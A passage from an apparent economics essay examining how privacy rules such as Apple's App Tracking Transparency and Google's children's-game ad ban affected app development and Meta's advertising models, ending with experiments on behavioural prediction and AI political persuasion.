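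Developers who made games for both age groups shifted some of their effort to games the ban did not affect. They became 4 percent less likely to release a feature update for an affected game and 6 percent more likely to release one for an unaffected game. The overall loss of work may therefore be smaller than the main comparison suggests, since some of the comparison games gained from the ban. The shift also suggests that the ban did not discourage behavioural prediction in general. It protected children, but it gave developers a reason to put more work into games that could still use targeted advertising.

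### How much tracking ATT removed

ATT affected far more apps. In *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) analysed billions of ad views on Apple devices in 19 countries. The fall in the trackable American share mentioned earlier, from about 73 to 18 percent, comes from their data.

An advertisement shown to a trackable user sold for 51 percent more than one shown to an untrackable user. If an untrackable view sold for $1, the average view was worth about $1.37 before ATT (73 percent at $1.51 and 27 percent at $1) and $1.09 afterwards. Kraft and colleagues put the resulting loss of advertising revenue at 21 percent, a figure that assumes the two prices stayed the same. App developers reported losses of 25 to 30 percent or more to Britain's competition authority, according to PPC Land.

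The loss of tracking data shrank a little over time. Nowak, Janssen and Figge (2025), in *Opt-In to Innovation?*, cite industry figures in which the share of users who agreed to tracking rose from 16 percent in May 2021 to an average of 34 percent in 2023. Agreement ranged from 7 percent in educational apps to 37 percent in games.

Apple also left each publisher a second identifier that works across all of that publisher's apps on a device but is useless to other companies. A publisher with ten games can still see that the same person plays three of them, but a developer with only one app learns nothing new from the identifier.

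Some developers could also try to get around the rule. In an early study of 1,759 apps in Britain by Kollnig and others, which Kraft and colleagues summarise, the share of apps that could read the advertising identifier fell from 51 to 25 percent. Many apps could still collect enough details about a device to fingerprint it, although Apple bans fingerprinting. In a later study that Nowak and colleagues cite, 87 percent of the iPhone apps examined did not collect device identifiers for advertising without permission.

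### Whether developers did less work after ATT

Nowak and colleagues studied 588,068 iPhone apps from June 2019 to September 2021. They counted an app as affected if it contained software from an advertising network before Apple announced ATT in June 2020. About half of the apps met this definition. They identified feature updates by training GPT-3.5, a language model, to separate release notes that described new features or content from those that described only maintenance.

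Feature updates became less frequent in both groups after the announcement, but the drop was smaller among the affected apps. The main estimate is that an affected app got 0.008 more feature updates a month, or about 11 percent more, than if it had followed the other apps' trend. The difference is about 4 percent with the keyword method that Kircher and Foerderer used. Nowak and colleagues suggest that developers worked harder on their apps to make up for less effective advertising.

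The two groups probably would not have followed the same path without ATT, though. Among apps without advertising, feature updates rose in the year before the announcement, overtaking those of the other group, then fell steeply from the end of 2020. The comparison would count that rise and fall as an effect of ATT, whatever the cause. The study also starts the "after" period at the announcement, so most of that period came before any user saw the prompt.

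*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, revised June 2026) compared iPhone apps with Android apps over the 18 months around April 2021. In figures Cheyre and colleagues presented in March 2026, about 16 percent fewer new apps entered Apple's store than the trend in Google's store would predict, and about 7 percent more left. Almost all of the drop in new apps came in the first two months, after which entry recovered.

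Updates fell too. In an average month 6.8 percent of apps received one, and ATT lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points, or about a tenth, which is modest but not negligible. Cheyre and colleagues call the drop economically trivial, as they do any effect with a Cohen's d below 0.3. Cohen's d is the size of an effect divided by how much the outcome varies between apps. For updates, it is 0.036. But most apps get no update in a typical month, so the variation is large compared with the average. By this standard, updates could have fallen by more than three quarters and the effect would still have counted as trivial.

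The two studies can both be right because they use different comparisons. Suppose that before ATT, 7% of apps in every group were updated each month, and that afterwards the figure is 6% for iPhone apps with advertising, 5% for iPhone apps without it, and still 7% for Android apps. A researcher who looks only at iPhone apps would find that those with advertising did better than those without, while one who compares iPhone with Android would find that updates fell on iPhone. The comparison with Android can also miss part of the effect, because many developers publish in both stores and one who loses iPhone revenue may cut work on both versions of an app.

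Popular games seem to have adapted best. *Is data privacy a losing game?* (Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu, 2026) covers the top 5,000 games in the United States from 2020 to 2023. After ATT, revenue per player in iPhone games rose relative to Android games. Their developers released more major updates and redesigned the menus that sell extra content. However, fewer new games entered the market, and revenue became more concentrated in established ones. As with Google's ban, developers who were already successful ended up in a stronger position.

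### Changes inside the apps

Developers build apps partly from software development kits, which are ready-made components from other companies. An advertising network's component, for example, fetches advertisements and sends back data about the user. Cheyre and colleagues counted four types of component before and after ATT.

| Type of component | Average number per app, both stores | Change in iPhone apps relative to Android |
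|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1.09 | −0.094 |
| Choosing between advertising networks | 0.21 | −0.041 |
| Login | 1.05 | +0.023 |
| Payments | 0.54 | +0.011 |

Developers removed about one advertising component for every eleven apps. They added roughly one login component for every 43 apps and one payment component for every 91. Developers of the most popular apps, which are over-represented in these data, removed more advertising components and added more payment components per app, but they cut back on login components instead of adding them.

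Cheyre and colleagues read this as a slight move away from advertising. The login components may also have helped companies track users without Apple's identifier, because someone who signs in with an email address is easy to recognise on the next visit or in another app by the same company. The researchers acknowledge that this first-party tracking may have replaced some of the tracking that ATT blocked.

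Some Android developers made a more selective change after the GDPR. Jin and others found that developers who sold only in the EU used fewer components from large suppliers that collected sensitive information and more from large suppliers that did not, according to a 2024 draft by Cheyre and colleagues. This change of method reduced the personal data involved, but the study does not show how it affected the apps' ability to predict behaviour.

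*A Dollar for Your Data* (Hueller, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 1,000 health and fitness apps from 2018 to 2021. After ATT, iPhone apps that had relied heavily on connected data cut their data connections relative to similar Android apps, and apps that tracked users intensively cut the most. The researchers distinguish between what a connection does for the app's users and what it earns from their data, and argue that ATT reduced only the earnings. If they are right, some connections existed mainly because the data were worth money. Dropping these connections may also have removed useful functions, so this is one of the few results that may point to a change in what apps can do.

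### Hardly any move to paid apps

Before ATT, Facebook warned that the rule would force developers of free apps to charge for them. Kesler tested this in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, using monthly data from February to December 2021 on more than 580,000 iPhone apps and a larger number of Android apps. PPC Land describes a revised version from July 2026 that follows the iPhone apps for four years after Apple introduced the prompt.

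ATT raised the share of iPhone apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in every 10,000. During 2021, 1,535 of the iPhone apps introduced a price and 1,340 dropped one. Among apps that charged at some point that year, the average price rose from $4.87 to $4.96.

The share of apps that sold extra content or subscriptions rose by about 0.1 percentage points. That estimate is less reliable, because iPhone and Android apps were already diverging on this measure before the prompt. Among apps that said they tracked users, the share rose by a further 0.75 percentage points, which is still small for a rule that cut advertising revenue by about a fifth.

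The longer record shows no delayed switch to charging users. The share of apps still in the store that charged a price was 10.9 percent at the start, 11.7 percent two years after ATT, and 10.4 percent by 2025. The share selling extra content or subscriptions rose more, from 21.8 to 27.1 percent, but that trend had begun before ATT and also appeared on Android. Kesler also checked whether developers had shown more advertisements instead. In hundreds of thousands of user reviews, the share that mentioned advertisements and gave one star did not rise during 2021.

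Payments were evidently a poor substitute for advertising, even after advertising became less profitable. Most people are used to free apps, and a developer that starts charging can lose most of its users. In the two-capability model, this means ε between payments and advertising was low, so making advertising less profitable moved few developers to payments. They had more reason to look for other data that would keep advertising profitable.

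### More data about identified users

Kesler found signs that developers did this. Apple requires each new or updated app to carry a privacy label, on which the developer lists the types of data the app collects and whether they are linked to the user's identity. A recipe app that counts how often people open each recipe collects unlinked data, but if it stores the count under the user's email address, the data are linked.

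Among iPhone apps that survived from 2021 to 2025, the share that disclosed any data collection rose from 16.9 to 40.9 percent, according to PPC Land. The share that disclosed collecting data linked to the user rose from 10.4 to 24.1 percent. The increase was mainly in identifiers, contact details, records of how people used the app, and technical diagnostics. Disclosure of health and other sensitive data hardly changed.

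Newer apps disclosed more data collection than older ones. In July 2025, 25 percent of the apps in the original group reported collecting linked data, compared with 37 percent of all other apps, most of which had entered after ATT. Contact details, such as names and email addresses, accounted for most of the difference. PPC Land concludes that ATT changed what developers knew about their users but not their business models.

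The labels do not prove that data collection grew. Apple introduced them in December 2020, and an older app needed one only when its developer next updated it. A minority of apps had a label in 2021, but 85 percent did by 2025. If 40 percent of surviving apps had a label in 2021 and 85 percent did in 2025, the share of labelled apps that disclosed linked data would have risen only from 26 to 28 percent. Almost all of the apparent growth in data collection would then come from more apps having labels.

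The comparison between older and newer apps has the same problem. Every new app must have a label, but an old app that nobody has updated may not. If only two thirds of the older apps had a label, that alone would explain why 25 percent of older apps disclosed linked data, compared with 37 percent of newer ones.

The mix of linked and unlinked data that apps disclosed is better evidence. Apps from before ATT were more likely to report unlinked data, while later apps reported linked data more often, which narrowed the gap between the two. Missing labels would lower both figures, so they cannot easily explain a shift from one kind to the other. But subscriptions were spreading in the same years, and apps that sell them often ask people to create an account, so developers may have collected more email addresses even without ATT. PPC Land reports no equivalent figures for Android, which might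 have helped tell the two explanations apart.

Developers also write the labels themselves. Some may have started to report collection they had left out before, and others may still leave it out. Even an accurate label does not show how much data an app collects or how well the developer can make predictions from that data. An email address used to restore a saved game looks the same on the label as one used to build a profile of the player.

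It is still plausible that developers moved towards first-party data, since a login gives them much of what the identifier used to provide. Login components increased slightly on average, which supports this, though they decreased in the most popular apps. But the evidence for a large increase in data collection *because of* ATT is weaker than the headline figures suggest. If developers did switch to first-party data, the change resembles the British mills' switch to Indian cotton more than the carmakers' switch to electric motors, because developers replaced an input and kept the same product.

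### Why a ban and a prompt had different effects

Google's ban reduced feature updates by about a sixth, while the studies of ATT disagree on whether it reduced development at all. One reason for the difference is that the ban could cost developers more advertising revenue. Kircher and Foerderer cite industry estimates that personal identifiers can double what an Android developer earns from an advertisement, so a game that lost them for every player could lose up to half of its advertising revenue. Publishers lost less under ATT, about a fifth, because some users agreed to tracking and many were already untrackable.

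Developers of children's games also had fewer ways to replace lost ad revenue. Children seldom have money to spend, which limits sales of extra content. Google had forbidden developers to collect data that identified a child, so they could not turn to first-party data either. iPhone developers, by contrast, could still ask adults to subscribe or sign in.

At the same time, developers could leave children's games more easily than they could leave the iPhone. A studio could move its artists and programmers to a game for teenagers, often with the same tools and in the same store. Nowak and colleagues point out that ATT covered so much of Apple's store that developers had few unaffected apps to move to. They could have put more work into Android, but iPhone users were too valuable to give up. Many therefore tried to earn more from the apps they already had.

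The narrow ban made children's games less profitable, so developers moved their work to games that could still target their players. The broad restriction mostly led developers to adapt the products they had. The ban came closer to changing what developers worked on, but researchers did not observe them building a different kind of technology in either case.

### Most prediction happens outside the app

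App updates are a poor measure of AI research. In Kircher and Foerderer's data, individuals rather than companies made about 86 percent of the games. A solo developer of puzzle games is unlikely to invent a new method of behavioural prediction, and doesn't need to, because an advertising network's systems predict which ads each player will tap. The developer installs the network's component, sends it data, and receives ads and payment.

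Nowak and colleagues found 1,736 advertising components in iPhone apps, and those of large companies such as Google were among the most common. A few networks therefore make predictions for many apps. If ATT led one of them to develop a better way to predict behaviour without the identifier, every app using that network could benefit, even if the app's developer had done no research.

The update counts could even move in the opposite direction from AI development. These studies count a puzzle game that adds twenty levels as innovative. If its developer installs a new version of an advertising component with a much better prediction model, the release notes will probably mention only "bug fixes and performance improvements", and the researchers will record the update as maintenance.

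## How advertising companies responded to losing tracking data

Advertising networks make most of the predictions that app developers rely on, so a data rule can steer this research only if it changes what the networks' engineers build. The fullest record of their response comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. Apple's ATT rule cut off much of the data that Meta's systems had learned from. By 2026 Meta was building far larger models to predict behaviour, and its advertising revenue had more than doubled. It is much less clear whether the rule contributed to either change.

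### What advertisers lost

An advertiser on Meta can choose a goal for each advertisement. If a shoe shop asks for clicks, Meta shows the advertisement to people likely to tap on it, and its own apps record whether they do. If the shop asks for purchases, which advertisers call *conversions*, Meta has to predict who will buy. Most people buy on the shop's own website or app, so Meta can learn from a purchase only if the shop reports it and Meta can match it to someone who saw the advertisement. On Apple devices, ATT made that matching depend on the person's permission.

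*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that the click-through rate of advertisements optimised for conversions fell by 37 percent after ATT, equivalent to a drop from 100 clicks per 10,000 viewers to about 63. An earlier version, *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (Aridor and Che, 2024), got this figure by comparing conversion-optimised advertisements with the same advertisers' click-optimised ones, which needed much less outside data.

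Clicks are only an indirect sign of how well Meta predicts purchases, but Meta could still see every click in its own apps after ATT. ATT hid many purchases from Meta, so a drop in recorded purchases could just mean that more purchases went unrecorded. The fall in clicks is therefore fairly good evidence that ATT reduced what the system could do, at least at first. The estimate would be too high if advertisers moved their best advertisements to campaigns optimised for clicks.

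Online shops shifted some of their advertising spending from Meta to Google, but this didn't make up for the loss. Aridor and colleagues estimate that shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost between 8 and 40 percent of their total revenue, relative to shops that had relied on it less. The estimate depends on the statistical method, so the size of the loss is less certain than the fact that there was one. An earlier working paper gave a single figure of 37 percent. Small shops suffered most. The 2024 version also reports 26 percent fewer orders from new customers, who are the hardest for a shop to find by itself.

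*Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, a policy summary of the same research, concludes that other advertising networks were poor substitutes for Meta. In the two-capability model, making data more expensive moves research away from a capability only if customers can easily switch to something else. If Meta's customers had few good alternatives, Meta had much more reason to repair its predictions than to abandon them.

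### What Meta told investors in 2022

Meta announced a plan to repair the predictions. On 2 February 2022, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Apple's changes and new European regulation were leaving less data for personalised advertising. In response, the company was "rebuilding a lot of our ads infrastructure", according to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022).

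On the same call, the finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8 percent of its 2021 revenue, though he said the company couldn't be precise. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, said that Meta had become worse at choosing whom to show an advertisement. She also said that advertisers found it harder to tell whether their advertisements worked, because purchase data arrived late and with less detail.

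Sandberg expected that rebuilding the system to perform well with less data would take several years. Part of the work was automating the choice of audience. A shop that used to specify women aged 25 to 40 who like running would instead let Meta's software look for likely buyers.

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), held in July, Zuckerberg repeated an earlier claim that advances in AI let Meta deliver better personalised advertisements "while using less data". He did not say how much less. He also said that Meta would learn more about people's interests by getting them to deal with businesses inside its own apps. One product, already used by 40 percent of advertisers, was an advertisement that opens a chat with the business in Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp. When someone taps on one, Meta learns of their interest without any report from the business's website.

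The third approach Sandberg described was to improve the channel advertisers use to send their own marketing records directly to Meta. Meta was also testing ways to measure an advertisement's effect while revealing less about individuals.

Only part of this plan was data-saving innovation. The chat advertisements replaced tracking data with first-party data. The direct channel was a better way of getting data from other companies. When Zuckerberg spoke of "less data", he seems to have meant less data about people's activity outside Meta's apps, since the company was trying to collect more about their activity inside them.

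As money became tight, Zuckerberg announced on the July call that Meta would slow hiring and that many teams would shrink, but he kept the new advertising infrastructure among the company's long-term priorities. Sandberg said it was still "pretty early days" for doing the same targeting and measurement with less data.

In October, Meta (2022) forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, an increase of $1–7 billion over 2022, and said that AI capacity accounted for almost all of the increase. It did not say how much of the new capacity was for advertising. Meta then scaled the plan back and spent about $28 billion in 2023, less than in 2022. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that the loss of tracking data caused a large rise in spending.

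### How Meta's newer models work

In November 2025, Meta described the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which it had launched earlier that year. GEM is a foundation model, a large general model that supports many specialised ones. Meta trains it on ads and how people respond to them, and on what people do with ordinary posts. Some inputs are fixed facts, such as a person's age and location or an ad's format. Others are sequences of events, such as the posts someone viewed and the ads they clicked on, in order.

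Older systems compressed a person's history into a short summary before making a prediction, which could discard useful details. GEM keeps the full sequence available while it computes how a person's past actions relate to a particular advertisement. Suppose someone watches three videos about camping, opens an advertisement for a tent and leaves without buying. A summary might record only an interest in the outdoors, while the full sequence suggests that this person has been choosing a tent and hasn't bought one yet.

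GEM also uses behaviour in one app to improve predictions in another, so how someone responds to a video advertisement on Instagram can affect what they see on Facebook. Hundreds of smaller, faster models pick most of the advertisements, and GEM trains them partly by having them imitate its predictions. Those predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model learns from them, so an extra component corrects them using the latest results.

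Meta introduced its Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram in late 2025 and described it in March 2026. The model is designed to run quickly, because Meta has to choose an advertisement in a fraction of a second, while a chatbot can take several seconds to reply. The older approach processed each pairing of a person and an advertisement separately, so with 500 candidate advertisements it would process the same person's history 500 times. The new model processes the history once and reuses the result for every candidate, which makes it practical to use long histories that previously took too much computing and storage.

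In August 2026, Meta explained another way to divide the work. A large model reads thousands of a person's past actions in advance and stores the result. When the person opens the app, a smaller model combines the stored result with their latest activity and ranks the advertisements. Meta's engineers found that predictions kept improving as the histories of past actions got longer. Histories that mixed views, clicks and purchases also worked better than histories of just one kind of action.

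| Published | Model | Gains Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GEM | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more in the Facebook Feed |
| March 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model | 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users on Instagram |
| August 2026 | Two-stage history model, with other improvements | 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook, 3.5% more advertisement clicks on Facebook |

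These gains may overlap, since the August figures are cumulative and the history model is part of GEM, so they shouldn't be added together. Getting 5 percent more conversions is worth a lot of money to a company of Meta's size, but we can't tell from that figure whether Meta has recovered what it lost in 2021, because the 37 percent drop was in clicks on one type of advertisement and Meta made many other changes between then and 2025.

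A rise in conversions also does not show that the models became more persuasive, since some of the extra buyers might have bought anyway.

### More data, not less

Meta's new models are designed to use longer histories and more kinds of record, which suggests that scarcity did not lead the company to economise on data. Meta reports that GEM gets four times as much improvement from a given amount of data and computing as the company's original ranking models did. But Meta presents this efficiency as a reason to train GEM on a larger scale, and it plans to add more text, images, audio and video from across its apps, so GEM is still a data-intensive innovation.

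The engineers work hardest to save computing power. In a second post from August 2026, Meta explains how it doubled the efficiency of GEM's training while increasing the total computing power used in training fourfold within a year. One technique splits a person's history into blocks of 64 items and compares each item only with others in its block. For a history of 6,400 items, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 41 million to about 410,000. This makes longer histories practical, which gives Meta a reason to use more data about each person.

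The two-input model predicts data-saving research when data is scarce, but Meta's engineers behave more like people who have plenty of data and are short of computing. Meta's engineering posts are an imperfect guide to its research, because the company chooses what to publish and may prefer to discuss hardware rather than personal data. Still, these posts describe its most important advertising models, and reducing the need for behavioural records is not one of the main aims of that work.

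Meta's use of models that analyze the content of an advertisement is one partial exception. Meta says these models help most when an advertisement is new and few people have responded to it. This approach needs less data, and it resembles the page analysis in the earlier examples because it draws on what an advertisement is about. But Meta uses it alongside people's histories rather than replacing them.

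The models also don't rely entirely on first-party data. The histories they use include purchases, many of which happen outside Meta's apps, and Meta doesn't say what share of the records comes from other companies. It can still receive such records about people who agree to tracking and about many people who don't use Apple devices. Because ATT removed only part of Meta's outside data, the models don't show what the company could do without any.

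### Did losing data lead to better predictions?

Apple's rule may have backfired by forcing Meta to become better at prediction. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it. Meta lost data in 2021, said in 2022 that it was rebuilding its systems because of this, and later reported better predictions and much higher revenue. It earned $114.4 billion from advertising in the first half of 2026, 30 percent more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). In the third quarter it earned another $63.1 billion, up 26 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). This brought its advertising revenue for the first nine months to about $177 billion, compared with $82 billion in the same months of 2022.

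However, revenue is a poor measure of prediction. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each. Roughly two-fifths of the growth therefore came from showing more advertisements, which could happen without better prediction. Higher prices may reflect better targeting, but they also rise when more businesses compete for the same space. EconoTimes notes that Meta credited AI with helping but did not say how much of the growth came from AI.

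Capital spending is even harder to interpret. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But it is also trying to build some of the world's most advanced general AI models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October, so much of its new computing capacity would probably exist even if it had never sold ads on iPhones.

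Meta also had reasons unrelated to Apple to improve its predictions, including competition from TikTok. On the February 2022 call, Zuckerberg said that people were spending more time on short videos, including Meta's own Reels, which earned less than the older feeds. Meta needed to learn which videos people would watch and which advertisements would work between them.

Meta was also changing its feeds, which had mostly shown posts from friends and accounts that people followed. By mid-2022, software was choosing about 15 percent of the posts in the Facebook feed from other accounts, and Meta expected that share to more than double by the end of 2023. Choosing posts by strangers requires much more prediction than showing posts from friends. A large new recommendation model had already increased the time people spent watching Reels in Facebook's video player by 15 percent. Meta therefore had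 good reason to invest in behavioural prediction even where it had lost no data, since ATT did not hide what people watched inside its apps.

General progress in AI probably matters more. GEM borrows many of its methods from large language models, which improved enormously between 2021 and 2025. Meta would surely have tried these methods on advertising even with its tracking data intact, and might have gained more from them, since its models improve with longer and more varied user histories. If so, ATT made Meta's predictions worse than they would otherwise have been, even though they are better than before the rule.

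The 2022 statements are also less reliable than private research plans would be. Meta's growth had slowed, and investors wanted to know why and what the company would do about it. On the February call, an analyst asked about its "workarounds". Executives had an incentive to blame Apple for the slowdown and to present the damage as fixable with good engineering. They probably were rebuilding the advertising system, since that would have been an odd thing to invent, but they may have exaggerated how much of the work was due to ATT.

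Meta could still afford to do research after ATT. In the third quarter of 2022, its revenue was 4 percent lower than a year earlier, but it spent $9.2 billion on research and development, up from $6.3 billion. That total includes virtual reality, so it doesn't show how much went to advertising. Still, a company this rich can lose a lot of revenue and keep increasing its research budget, which few app developers could do.

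A better test would compare Meta with a company that faced the same advances in AI but lost less tracking data. Google's search business is the obvious candidate. Wehner argued that Apple's rules for browsers left search advertising with far more outside data than Meta had, and Google reported strong ad sales to online shops in the months when Meta's slowed. If Meta's predictions had improved faster than Google's after 2021, relative to their earlier trends, that would be evidence that having less data helped. Neither company publishes comparable measures of accuracy over time, so outsiders can't run this test.

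ATT made Meta's predictions less accurate at first, and probably led the company to rebuild its advertising system sooner and rely more on data from its own apps. It did not lead Meta to abandon behavioural prediction or give it lower priority. It is unknown whether ATT has made Meta's predictions better than they would otherwise be, but I doubt it.

### Easier to track, and easier to predict?

Losing some people's data can also improve the remaining data, without any new invention. In a 2023 paper, *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz studied a company that tracks visitors to many travel websites and predicts who will buy. After the GDPR, the company saw 12.5 percent fewer visitors in Europe than expected from the trend elsewhere, but it could follow the remaining visitors for longer.

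Aridor, Che and Salz suggest that people who cared about privacy used to protect themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Suppose Anna visits a hotel website ten times and deletes her cookies after each visit, while Ben visits ten times and keeps his. The tracking company records eleven people, ten of whom appear to have come once and never returned. If Anna can refuse tracking instead, her ten false records disappear and only Ben's accurate one is left. The company has less data, but a model trained on it is less likely to predict that almost nobody comes back.

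Consistent with this explanation, the average remaining visitor became more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the company's lost revenue. The company's predictions did not clearly worsen, and calculations in the paper suggest that they could eventually improve. These results don't show that people became easier to predict, but they are a reason not to measure a rule's effect by the number of records it removes.

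The same benefit is probably smaller under ATT. An iPhone's advertising identifier normally stays the same for a long time, so there were fewer false records to remove. Far more people also refused tracking, and the improvement helps only with people who can still be tracked.

### Which companies kept the data

Meta could still use data on the behaviour of billions of people in its own apps. A company that only tracks people across other businesses' websites has no such data, and it can lose customers as well as data under a privacy rule. When European websites briefly cut their use of outside technology after the GDPR, they were more likely to keep the largest suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that concentration among technology suppliers rose by 17 percent in the week after the law took effect. Most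 of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

The overall increase in concentration faded by the end of 2018, as websites returned to their earlier suppliers, but it persisted in advertising. A larger market share gives a supplier more data to learn from and more advertisements over which to spread the cost of a model. However, market share does not measure research, and one large supplier will not necessarily develop better predictions than several small ones would have. If concentration lasts, a rule meant to weaken behavioural prediction could shift that work to the companies best equipped to do it.

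### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google came closer than Meta to inventing a form of advertising that needs less personal data. In 2019 it launched the Privacy Sandbox, a project to replace the cookies that let advertising companies follow people across websites. In January 2020 it announced that it would remove these cookies from its Chrome browser within two years.

The replacements kept much of the information on the user's device. In one, Topics, the browser worked out a person's interests from the websites they had recently visited and gave advertisers up to three general subjects, such as fitness or travel, instead of a list of websites. Another, Protected Audience, let a shop advertise to people who had looked at its products. The browser ran the auction for the advertising space so that companies could not combine each person's visits into a profile.

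Google postponed the removal of cookies several times and abandoned it in July 2024. In October 2025 it retired most of the technologies meant to replace them, citing low adoption. Advertising companies had complained that the replacements worked less well than cookies, and competitors feared they would give Google more power over the market, a concern that Britain's competition authority had investigated. Once it was clear that cookies would stay, few companies had a reason to adopt a less effective alternative.

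The project shows that the *threat* of scarcity can produce data-saving inventions. Google and its partners spent years developing and testing these tools while every company still had cookies. But the tools also needed customers who believed that the old data would really disappear. Cotton machinery found buyers because the mills had already lost their American supply and many expected the shortage to last.

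Even if the Privacy Sandbox had succeeded, it would have changed only the method of targeting. Its tools gave advertisers less information about each person but were still meant to predict which advertisement that person would respond to.

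## Experiments on how far prediction and persuasion depend on personal data

Researchers can isolate the effect of personal data by withholding it from a system for randomly chosen users and comparing the results. Meta's results after 2021 don't isolate the effect of tracking data on its predictions, because too much else changed at the same time. In the experiments, systems that pick advertisements and products get much worse without personal data, while chatbots that argue for a political position become only slightly less persuasive.

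### Advertising without outside purchase records

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, experimented on the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. These campaigns used purchase records from outside the platforms to find likely buyers. For a small share of each campaign's audience, the researchers had the system look for people likely to click instead, which requires no outside data. They also withheld each version of the campaign from some people at random, so that they could count only the customers who would not have bought without the advertisements.

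The median cost of gaining a customer rose 31 percent, from $38.16 with the purchase records to $49.93 without them. About 90 percent of campaigns did worse without the records, and small advertisers lost more than large ones.

The experiment removed only one use of outside data, and Meta still had all the data from its own apps, so a complete loss of outside data might do more damage. But Meta's engineers had no chance to adapt. Wernerfelt and colleagues point out that the design cannot capture research into new ways of targeting, which is the response that matters most for steering. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which gains if people believe tracking data is valuable. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it over its findings.

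### Recommendations without any personal data

An experiment at Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, removed far more data. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied 555,800 customers and stopped the homepage's recommendation algorithm from using any personal data about a randomly chosen group of them. Purchases fell by 81 percent, according to Harvard Business Review (2024). That figure probably covers only purchases that began with a homepage recommendation, since customers could still search for products themselves.

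Without personal data, the algorithm recommended a narrower range of products, and Sun and colleagues found that niche merchants suffered most. USC Marshall's summary of the study, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, reports that large, well-known merchants lost little. Among customers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, people from smaller towns and those new to the site. The larger drop among new customers is surprising, because Alibaba presumably had the fewest records about them. Perhaps even a few records greatly improve recommendations, or perhaps experienced customers find what they want without help.

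Alibaba's loss was probably so large because the algorithm lost the company's own first-party data, which ATT does not restrict. Predicting what a customer wants is also especially hard on a homepage, because the customer has only just arrived. Someone who searches for "waterproof hiking boots" has told the shop most of what it needs to know. Goldfarb and Tucker found a similar pattern in advertising, where European privacy law hurt ads most on websites with general content. Predictions therefore depend less on personal data when the company has other evidence of what someone wants at that moment.

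Both experiments took data away from a system designed to use it. The results show how much a company stands to lose at first, and so how strong its incentive to adapt would be, but not how well it could predict after several years of work on other methods.

### Predicting choices from psychology experiments

Some kinds of behavioural prediction need no tracking data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on published data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text and used the texts to train Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available language model from Meta. Training took about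 five days on a single chip.

To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants from training and measured the probability it gave to the choices those people made. The paper reports logarithmic scores, which convert to a typical probability of 64 percent for Centaur, 56 percent for Llama without the extra training, and 57 percent for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on tasks it had not seen in training, including a game with three options, where its typical probability was 66 percent and the specialised model's was 38 percent.

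Centaur still uses information about the person whose choice it predicts, because the text it is given includes all of that person's earlier choices in the session. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much the rest of the text matters. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with a misleading instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions became less accurate but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two.

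Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers, rather than on understanding the task. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly argues that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of mind, but a company that only wants accurate forecasts might not care. Liu and Ding's test also suggests that some of Centaur's accuracy comes from the person's own recent behaviour, which any company can record when people use its service.

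Centaur could not replace Meta's advertising models. Its developers tested it on games, moral choices and logic problems rather than on everyday purchases, and its training data contain little about participants' age, personality or income. It might predict which of two tents someone would choose after reading the reviews, but it cannot predict who needs a tent. Researchers can use data from volunteers to learn how people generally choose, but they need records about a particular person to predict what that person wants this week. A rule like ATT would mainly affect predictions about particular people.

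### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation, averaged across versions of the experiment.

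The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and their knowledge of the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each.

| Change | Additional shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | +1.6 |
| Further training to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | +2.3 |
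| The same, with commercial models | +0.6 |
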